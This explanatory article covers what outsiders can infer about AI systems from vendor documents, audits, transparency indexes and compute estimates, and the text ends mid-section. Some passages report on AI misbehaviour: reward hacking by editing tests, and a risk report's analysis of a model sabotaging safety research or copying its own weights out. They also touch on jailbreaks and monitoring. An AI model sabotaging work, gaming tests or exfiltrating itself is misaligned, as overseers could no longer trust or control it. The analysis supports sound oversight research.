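# What outside researchers can infer about AI systems from vendor marketing, documentation and testing

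## Kinds of access and kinds of outside study

Outside study of an AI system is research by people who do not work for the company behind it and cannot see its internal records. These include university researchers, journalists, campaign groups and regulators. Some study a vendor, which is any company that offers an AI system to others, such as a CV-screening tool or a chatbot. Others study a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs are also vendors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. How much outside research can establish depends on which parts of a system the researchers had access to.

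### The model and the deployed system

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn input text into output text. A deployed system is what a customer uses, and it combines the model with hidden instructions, routing, search, filters and an interface. Suppose someone opens a chatbot in November and types, "Which flu strain is going round, and how does this year's vaccine work against it?"

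A user's app and subscription limit which models they can choose. Notebookcheck reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Plus subscribers got it in two products, Work and Codex, while GPT-5.6 Sol remained the top option in their ordinary chat window. Anyone can see this limit in the menu, but it still matters for research because two people who both "tested ChatGPT" that month may have tested different models.

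The interface then places the question after a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. Outsiders can see at most part of it. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for its current Claude models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The flu question calls for a search, so a different version may apply. The programmer Simon Willison describes a related gap in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The chatbot replied with detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to separate blocks of instructions for memory, search, files and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with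 Anthropic's acknowledgment that it publishes only one version.

Software may decide which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the same question might go to a different model a month later. In September 2025 the company began testing a rule that could send sensitive or emotional messages to another model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. By March 2026 users could turn automatic switching on or off, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), and TechRadar found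 it on by default.

Filters can also reroute a question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers in front of the model. These separate AI systems flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch this covered most biology questions, so the one about the flu vaccine might well have gone to Opus. Anthropic promised to tell users when a request was rerouted and said that more than 95% of sessions had no rerouting. That average doesn't apply to a researcher whose test questions all concern biology. In practice, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

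If the system searches the web, it typically writes its own query, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the text the model processes. The user sees the links in the answer, but usually not the pages the system found and discarded. The model then computes a reply from the hidden instructions, the search passages and the question, one fragment of a word at a time. Outsiders see none of this computation. Most chatbots also add some randomness, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later.

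Last, an output filter may block or replace the reply. The user sees the result but cannot study the filter separately from the steps before it, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out. Someone who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

Some interventions leave no visible trace. In the original system card for Fable 5 (a developer's published document about a model's uses, tests and safeguards), Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the user. Willison drew attention to this passage in the 319-page document in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company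 apologised and made the safeguard visible. Before that change, a tester would have seen only weaker answers and could easily have attributed them to the model's limits.

The same model weights can therefore be used in quite different products. Anthropic described Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. The company also reported that the model had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of its own chatbot, claude.ai. Those updates do not apply to Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to query the model, so a developer using the API would get the same model without the fix unless they wrote their own.

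### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed the language of boxes from software testing and extended it to AI.

Black-box access, which everyone with a chatbot account has, means a researcher can only send inputs and observe outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to search by trial and error for prompts that get past the safeguards.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. An API that returns the probability of each possible next word along with the text is close to black-box access, though the probabilities help an attacker or auditor search for weak points more efficiently. At the other end of the range, a researcher can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

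White-box access gives researchers full access to the model. They can read its weights and its activations, the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input. They can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number in the network or its input changed slightly, and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.

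Outside-the-box access covers non-public information around the model: training data, source code, development methods, deployment details, internal test results, logs and conversations with staff. It is separate from white-box access, since a researcher could have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on, or read all the company's internal test reports without ever using the model. Casper and colleagues treat the published model card, which is similar to a system card, as a minimal form of outside-the-box access because it gives only high-level details, far less than full training and testing records would. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but it is what most outsiders have.

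### Where the outside methods come from

The word "audit" in this field comes more from civil rights research than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In one common design, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. Because they assign the names at random, a gap in the replies suggests that the name caused it.

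Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning this kind of test on internet platforms and sketched five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users about their experience or collect records that users agree to share.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries to the platform, through its web pages or its API.
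- In a sock-puppet audit, computer programs pose as users.
- In a crowdsourced audit, recruited people do the testing.

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely for legal reasons. Scripts and fake accounts risked breaching platforms' terms of service and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a paid human tester probably did not. Later work adapted the scheme. Bandy's literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), sorted published audits into similar categories, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) gave API audits their own category.

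Of the four methods that matter most for studying AI vendors, sock-puppet audits and API probing derive from this taxonomy, while documentation analysis and practitioner interviews do not. Sandvig and colleagues deliberately left out questioning the platform, because a company breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it. The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed, arguing that technical tests must be part of a wider inspection that includes company documents and staff interviews. But it was writing about regulators, who can have legal powers to demand both. Academics are limited to the documents a vendor publishes and the people who agree to be interviewed.

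In **documentation analysis**, researchers code what vendors have published using a fixed list of questions. They gather websites, product papers, system cards and risk reports (developers' published arguments about how much risk their models pose and why), then record, for example, whether each vendor names the groups of people on whom it tested its product. The method needs no cooperation from vendors and can cover dozens of companies. Its weakness is that a vendor that reports no test may have skipped it or kept the result private.

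**Practitioner interviews** are conversations with people who build, sell, buy or work with a system. They can reveal details that rarely appear in public documents, such as an option the team rejected or a feature that customers switch off. Researchers can interview only people who are willing and legally free to speak. Faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer also distort what people report. Sandvig and colleagues raise this problem about surveys of users, and it applies equally to employees.

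**Sock-puppet audits** run simulated user accounts and record what the system shows them. If the accounts differ only in stated age, for example, any consistent difference in what they receive is probably due to age. Because the accounts use the public product, the results reflect every hidden step described above, but they don't show which step caused what. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that a simulated account is at best a proxy for a real person's activity.

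**API probing** means sending chosen queries through an API and inferring properties of the model from the outputs. For example, a program can submit thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, adapting a test long used on employers. Researchers can run many queries, control what they contain, and often choose the model version, but they can't test parts of the product that sit outside the API, such as the chatbot's system prompt.

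### What each method can answer

Outsiders ask what a vendor claims about a system, how the vendor built it, how it behaves, and what effect it has in use. With a hiring tool, the vendor might claim that it reduces bias. The question of how the vendor built it includes whose CVs were in the training data. The tool's behaviour is the scores it gives to matched applicants, and its effect is who gets the job, which also depends on whether recruiters follow the scores.

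Existing terms do not always distinguish these. Urman and colleagues (2024) cite the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which check its outputs for bias and other distortions. Under the division used for the hiring tool, Mittelstadt's impact audits are about behaviour, because they can show that the scores are skewed without showing that anybody lost a job.

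| Method | Vendor's claims | How the vendor built it | Behaviour | Effect in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation analysis | Direct evidence | What the vendor chose to disclose | The vendor's own test results | Little, mostly selected customer stories |
| Practitioner interviews | How staff and buyers understood them | First-hand accounts, hard to check | Anecdotes from daily work | Accounts of what people do with the outputs |
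| Sock-puppet audits | Can check some claims | Weak inference | Direct evidence on the deployed system, for the profiles simulated | What a user would see, not what they would then do |
| API probing | Can check some claims | Inference from outputs | Direct evidence on the model as the API serves it | None |

The last column is the emptiest. Surveys of real users and crowdsourced audits come closer to measuring effects than most of the methods in the table, but measuring effects properly usually takes records that the vendor or its customers hold. A common error is to treat evidence for one column as evidence for another. For instance, a web page that mentions bias testing is good evidence that the vendor claims to have tested for bias, but much weaker evidence that it did.

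### Two tests of reliability

One part of a study's reliability is repeatability, meaning that the same study, done again, gives the same answer. Repeatability can fail because two coders read a document differently, the model's outputs vary at random, or the system changed between the two attempts. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) describe the content that algorithms select as dynamic and short-lived, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a researcher who coded the original version of Fable 5's system card would have recorded a hidden safeguard, while one who coded the revised version would have recorded a visible one. Both would have been right at the time, so a useful study states the date, the version and the channel it examined.

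The other test of an answer is whether it matches what people later learn from a source closer to the facts. Which source is closer depends on the question. Training records would settle a dispute about how a vendor built a model, and logs of real conversations would be better evidence of a chatbot's behaviour than simulated ones. Repeatability does not guarantee a match, because ten careful teams could code the same marketing page identically and all be wrong about the product.

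Sandvig and colleagues describe a case from long before chatbots in which outsiders eventually got better evidence. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents across the US used to book flights on most airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. They could see the pattern from their terminals, but not the rule behind it or the reason for it. Federal investigations followed, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that giving its own flights preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

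## What vendors' websites and product papers reveal

Outsiders can rarely test hiring software because vendors keep their models private and the employee data behind many of them is sensitive. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues read vendors' own websites in April 2019, focusing on tools that score job applicants from questionnaires, games or recorded video. They wrote down each step, so their study is a good example of how documentation analysis works.

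### From 322 companies to 18

The researchers took the 300 best-funded start-ups in the recruiting category of Crunchbase, a database of companies. They added 22 more from reports by Upturn, a civil rights research group, and RedThread Research, an advisory firm. Of these 322 companies, 39 had no English-language website.

Hiring has four stages: finding candidates, screening them, interviewing and making offers. The study covered only companies that assess candidates at the screening stage, which ruled out job boards such as Monster.com and left 45. The researchers then excluded 22 that had no obvious predictive technology or offered no explicit assessment. A coding test that only checks whether answers are correct, for example, predicts nothing. They excluded five more that published too little to show what they did, leaving 18.

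Dropping those five probably made the industry look more open than it was, because it excluded the most secretive vendors from the results. Fourteen of the 18 vendors had 50 or fewer employees, and a small company's website may lack information only because nobody had time to write it.

The team then asked the same questions about every vendor:

- Features: does the assessment use questions, video, games or something else?
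- Target: what does it try to predict, such as sales revenue, a performance review or "grit"?
- Training data: does it use the client's data or the vendor's own?
- Validation: what does the vendor publish about checking that the assessment works?
- Fairness: what does it claim about bias, and how does it achieve that?

To answer them, the researchers followed every internal link, downloaded reports and watched webinars. They did not request product demonstrations, and they left out news articles and conference talks so that they searched for every vendor in the same way. These limits make the study easier to repeat but exclude whatever a salesperson would have told a serious buyer.

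### Three vendors' answers

The table below gives the answers for three of the 18 vendors.

| Vendor | Assessment | Data behind it | Validation information | Statement on bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HireVue | Games, questions, video | Client's data, or pre-built | None found | Four-fifths rule |
| pymetrics | Games | Client's data | Small case study | Four-fifths rule |
| Good&Co | Questions | Client's data, or pre-built | Multiple studies | Adverse impact |

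HireVue, the best-funded vendor in the sample with $93 million, advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". "Valid" has a fairly precise meaning in this field. Under 1978 guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), an employer can validate a test by showing that its scores track job outcomes, that it resembles the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. Raghavan and colleagues found a detailed account of HireVue's approach to bias but no information about validation.

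The company pymetrics built its games-based assessments from data on each client's own employees. It published a small case study and the code for its bias test. An outsider can see from the code how pymetrics defined bias, but not how any client's model scored. Researchers later measured the company's software directly.

Good&Co published the most, including fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions and a detailed audit of how scores differed between demographic groups. But it provided nothing similar for the algorithm that turned those scores into recommendations about "culture fit", which is the part an employer would act on. A table cell reading "multiple studies" hides that gap. A graded scale can help a little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), for example, scores vendors' answers about training data from one to three by how specific they are.

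Of the 18 vendors, 13 had no validation information on their websites, and two of the other five claimed only that they had validated their product. Fifteen mentioned bias in some form, but only seven discussed the compliance or adverse impact of their own assessments.

The paper also contains an attribution error, of a kind that is easy to make when copying from dozens of websites. Its table of sample quotations credits pymetrics with a statement that the "Pre-Hire assessment" shows no bias against women or minorities, but the main text credits the same statement to another vendor, Koru, and cites a Koru report.

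### Why so many vendors cited the same rule

Every vendor that made a concrete claim about removing bias focused on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the 1978 guidelines. Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 may put the employer at legal risk. Passing ten more women would raise the ratio to 0.8.

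Several vendors described much the same routine for meeting the threshold. They build a model and compare its selection rates between groups. If the gap is too large, they change the model or its data, for instance by removing inputs that correlate strongly with sex or race, and test again.

Raghavan and colleagues explain the pattern through US discrimination law. In a lawsuit over disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group), the plaintiff first shows a gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend the practice as valid and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. If a tool passes the four-fifths rule, the plaintiff's case may fail at the first step, and under the guidelines the employer has no duty to validate the tool.

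This may explain why the validation column was so empty. Vendors' customers had a legal reason to ask about selection rates, but validation had become a business decision. The main strength of comparing many vendors' documents is that it can reveal patterns like this one, which no single website would have shown.

The researchers acknowledged that they could not identify problems in any particular model, establish how well these tools work, or rule out that vendors were doing more than they disclosed. Even a truthful claim that a tool satisfies the four-fifths rule may not hold everywhere, because the ratio depends on who applies. A tool may pass with recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan and fail with people who left school early and want warehouse work in New York. It can also select equal shares of two groups while ranking the members of one group much less accurately, a problem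 known as differential validity.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues (2020) studied some of the same vendors from the perspective of UK law. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, they also found gaps between vendors' claims about addressing discrimination and the evidence for those claims. This agreement makes it less likely that the 2019 findings resulted from how one team read the material, though both teams examined only what vendors said.

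### When silence is informative

A blank in the validation column may mean that the vendor did not validate its product, validated it privately, or published the results elsewhere. How strongly a blank suggests a lack of validation depends mainly on how often vendors that validate their products publish the results.

Let *p* be the share of vendors that validate, and *q* the share of those that publish something about it. If vendors that don't validate publish nothing, the chance that a silent vendor has not validated is:

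(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If half of all vendors validated their products and 90% of those published the results, a vendor that published nothing would have a 91% chance of not having validated. If only 20% published, the chance would be 56%, barely above the 50% a reader would have assumed before looking. Nobody knows the publication rate, *q*, for hiring software, but there are ways to judge whether it is high or low.

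Vendors have commercial reasons both to publish validation studies and to withhold them. A good study helps to sell a product, so silence from a company that advertises a "highly valid" assessment is more suspicious than silence from one that makes no such claim. But *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) argues that hiring-software companies use trade secret law to deflect accountability, and a vendor might also show its studies only to paying clients. HireVue's silence therefore justifies asking for evidence, but not saying that the company had none.

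Outsiders should be able to infer much more from a missing document when the law requires its publication, but its absence can still have several explanations. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, so these counts don't show how many employers broke it.

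Some audits are also hard to find. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 that they knew to be public by early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulties in finding them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

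Medical AI products can have clinical evidence behind them even when no one has published a paper on them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. In March 2023, 34% had none. Yet EU rules require clinical evidence for certification, and the evidence that companies file is not public. Among 85 products that the researchers could follow over time, the share with no published paper fell from 61% in 2020 to 19% in 2023, though some of the later papers may report work that began after 2020.

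Researchers can avoid recording a feature as absent just because they found no public information about it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or updating business records with limited human involvement. They wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent, and "None found" when they had found no public information. Medical reviewers draw the same distinction. In *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise*, half the trials did not specify how staff concealed the next participant's group assignment. The reviewers treated this as a possible source of bias, not as proof that concealment had failed.

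Staufer and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps by asking companies to correct their entries within four weeks. Only 23% responded in any form, and developers sent substantive comments for just four of the 30 agents. Because a company that doesn't reply hasn't confirmed anything, most of the blanks stayed ambiguous.

Researchers can infer more from an omission when the company has published similar material about something else. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test results, but these nine often lacked published safety evaluations. Their developers can evidently run tests and write them up, so lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the gap. The gap still doesn't show that a developer skipped safety testing, since the developer may have run the tests and withheld unfavourable results.

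### Two documents from the same company

Researchers can learn more from documents when a company has described the same product to two audiences. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared medical devices' marketing with the public summaries of their FDA applications. The devices had gone through the FDA's 510(k) process. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this process requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test whether it improves patients' health.

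The FDA's website had no keyword search for these summaries, so the team went through clearances from November 2021 to March 2022 by hand. They screened 3,500 devices, looked up the summaries available for 1,100, and kept 119 that had significant software similar to that in devices on the FDA's list of AI products. They then sorted these by whether the two descriptions matched.

| Category | Marketing | FDA summary | Devices |
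| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adherent, with AI | Matches the summary | Mentions AI, machine learning or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm | 44 |
| Adherent, without AI | No mention of AI | No mention of AI | 52 |
| Contentious | Hints at AI, with words such as "smart" | No mention of AI | 8 |
| Discrepant | Claims AI or uses related language | No mention of AI | 15 |

Clark and colleagues found that 80.7% of devices were adherent and 12.6% discrepant. But these figures include 52 devices with no mention of AI in either place, which could hardly have failed the comparison. Of the other 67, whose marketing claimed or suggested AI, 15 (22%) were discrepant and another eight (12%) contentious. These percentages are more useful to a hospital choosing among products sold as AI.

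NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, was one of the discrepant devices. Its advertisement promised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics". The FDA summary described a system for measuring and displaying blood flow. It mentioned an algorithm but not AI, and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

The boundaries between categories are less clear than the percentages suggest. The phrase "predictive analytics" appears in the definitions of both contentious and discrepant marketing. The word "algorithm" in marketing could count towards a discrepancy, while a proprietary diagnostic algorithm in an FDA summary could make a device adherent. Another team might well classify a few devices differently. The combined total of 23 possible mismatches is probably more reliable than the split between eight and 15.

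A mismatch also doesn't show which document is wrong. The marketing may exaggerate, or the summary may leave out AI that the device uses, since applicants follow no standard format. In the news report *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, Aphinyanaphongs suggested that the marketing and technical staff may not talk to each other, or that a company may be trying to impress investors who won't check the details. Clark and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they wrote that they were not suggesting the devices were unsafe. A match doesn't prove that a description is true either, because both documents come from the same company.

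FDA summaries also have large gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. The summaries included a sample size for 46.7% of the devices, a bias assessment for 8.7%, and the demographics of the people studied for 4.5%. Researchers therefore usually cannot use them to check a marketing claim about accuracy across ethnic groups.

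### Whether disclosure has improved since 2019

The clearest improvement is in radiology. Antonissen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2023, the share of EU-certified products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence about effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs rose from 18% to 31%. The research did not become more independent, however. Researchers without ties to the vendor produced 49% of the papers in the earlier review and 45% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

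In hiring, New York's law has led to public audits that show how applicants of each sex and racial group fare, which product pages seldom do. The number of audits grew from 19 in the first six months to the 116 that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The law requires selection rates but not evidence that scores predict job performance, so vendors could comply fully and still publish as little about validation as they did in 2019.

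The legal pressure behind these disclosures may also weaken. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. If the guidelines are rescinded, vendors may have less reason to advertise the four-fifths rule. Researchers who later find fewer mentions of it could not assume that vendors had stopped testing, since the legal change could also explain the drop.

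Vendors of newer products also leave much about safety undisclosed. For the 30 agents in the 2025 index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Agents sold to businesses had the largest share of gaps, at 66%. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents to test their security, but it published neither the methods nor the results. The 2024 edition of the index also found poor disclosure on safety, but the selection criteria changed too much between editions for the two to show a trend.

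Outsiders cannot always check what a company discloses about its training data, even when it discloses more. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the training data of high-risk systems, including documentation of how companies collect and process it. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that fully validating the quality of training data often takes more access than existing rules require. Without the data, a reader has to trust the company's description, however detailed it is.

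## What frontier labs' published documents reveal

Frontier labs publish much more about their models, including long system cards and risk reports, than the hiring vendors of 2019 did about their tools. Researchers have built several systems for scoring such documents, but the scores mostly measure how much a lab has written about a subject. Labs also tend to leave out some basic facts, such as how much computing power a model took to train, so outsiders have to estimate them.

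### System cards and risk reports

A lab usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five frontier models and found that Anthropic's, for Claude 4.5, gave the most detailed account of the whole system. The documentation reports how the model did on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It also covers the risks of the model working as an agent, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it, for example by editing the test that checks its code. Other sections describe interpretability studies, in which researchers try to work out what the model's internal activations represent, and an assessment of the model's possible welfare. Anthropic also reports the tests it runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary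 commitments on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations. Meta's documents for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and fine-tuning, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses. A reader comparing all five labs on one risk may find that some barely mention it.

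A number in a system card can depend on evidence that readers can't see. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a score on a capability index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method comes from exam statistics. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model tested on only some of the benchmarks still gets a score on the common scale. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders can apply the method to public results but can't recalculate Anthropic's figure.

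A risk report uses test results as premises in an argument. In its pilot risk report of October 2025, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it would struggle to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed, and that existing safeguards would make sabotage harder still. It then examined specific routes to harm, such as the model deliberately doing poor work on safety research or copying its own weights out of the company. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's 2026 risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, with access to some unpublished evidence.

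An argument in this form is easier to criticise than a list of scores, because a reader can see which premises the conclusion needs. But some of the most important premises concern internal matters. For example, an outsider can judge whether good monitoring would reduce the risk of sabotage, but not how good Anthropic's monitoring is.

### Scoring what labs disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the best-known scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release.

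The researchers interpreted the fall as a reversal of earlier progress, but some of it may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on acquiring data, usage data and monitoring, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could have disclosed as much as the year before and still lost points. Measuring the change in behaviour alone would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

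Mamirov and colleagues used only public material, whereas the 2024 edition of the Stanford index had relied on information from developers. They first read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and rated the coverage of 11 categories as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% mentioned bias, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability. Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-related categories often fell below half, but interpretability is the only one for which their text gives a percentage that low. The larger problem was that cards mentioning safety or bias often gave little detail.

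The cards were also hard to compare. They used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A researcher who searched only for the heading "Intended use" would miss many cards that gave the same information under another name.

The team then built an automated scoring system. For each item on its list, a program searched the web for relevant documents, three language models independently labelled the evidence as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label decided the score. Safety evaluation carried 25% of the total and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. (The paper puts the number of items at 23, but its own table lists 36.)

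The gaps were largest for deception, an item worth four points per model, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points. They lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact, and 116 of 200 for child safety tests. Developers may have published some of the missing information, because the program counted any document it failed to find as absent.

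xAI scored around 80% in the Atlas, among the highest results, but shared last place in the Stanford index of the same month. The two results are compatible because the Atlas gives most weight to safety subjects, which xAI's documents emphasise, while the Stanford index also includes many questions about data, compute and use. But a headline that called xAI "transparent" or "secretive" based on either score would mislead readers who didn't know the questions.

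### Why a complete document can still be wrong

A completeness score measures whether a document addresses the items on a list and, in some systems, how specifically. Suppose three labs each write two pages about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The first lab correctly reports that 90% of attacks failed, and the second correctly reports that 90% succeeded. The third reports far too low an attack success rate because of a mistake in its test. All three could earn the full four points in the Atlas, even though the second lab's model is much less safe than the first's and the third lab's figure is false.

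Some researchers have checked whether documents support their claims, which is closer to checking whether the claims are true. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a public project that tests language models. It rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, using a three-point scale in line with guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Among safety claims alone, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

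The study estimates that between 33.5% and 42.8% of all claims are well supported, which is almost exactly the range you would get by treating the 412 claims as independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, about four and a half each, and a careless author probably leaves several claims in the same document unsupported, so the true range is likely somewhat wider. The sample also contains no system cards from frontier labs, which are usually longer than a typical Hugging Face card, so the finding that only 26% of safety claims have good support can't be assumed to hold for, say, Anthropic's system cards.

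A claim can come with a table of results and still rest on a faulty test, which people usually discover when someone else repeats it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether published results could be repeated, using about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of them, the report omitted at least one setting needed for even a minimal attempt, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, developers provided none of these settings and third parties provided 16.6%.

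Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the study, so few reports could be checked against another. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different prompts or subsets of questions, so a difference doesn't show that anyone reported falsely. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", a collection of competition problems, turned out to come from tests by the firm Artificial Analysis on a subset called MATH-500. A different score on the whole collection wouldn't have refuted it.

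### Estimating how much computing a model took

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. Labs seldom publish it for their leading models, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and training text:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) that are active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The network multiplies each active parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any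 one token.

For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, N is 2 × 10¹¹ and D is 2 × 10¹³. The estimate is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in a 2020 study of how models improve with scale, works well when both inputs are public. *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, an online essay that describes the study, gives GPT-3's size (N) as 175 billion parameters and its training text (D) as 300 billion tokens. With these inputs, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, within 1% of the figure OpenAI published. For closed models, the result is less reliable because N and D have to be guessed.

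The other route starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

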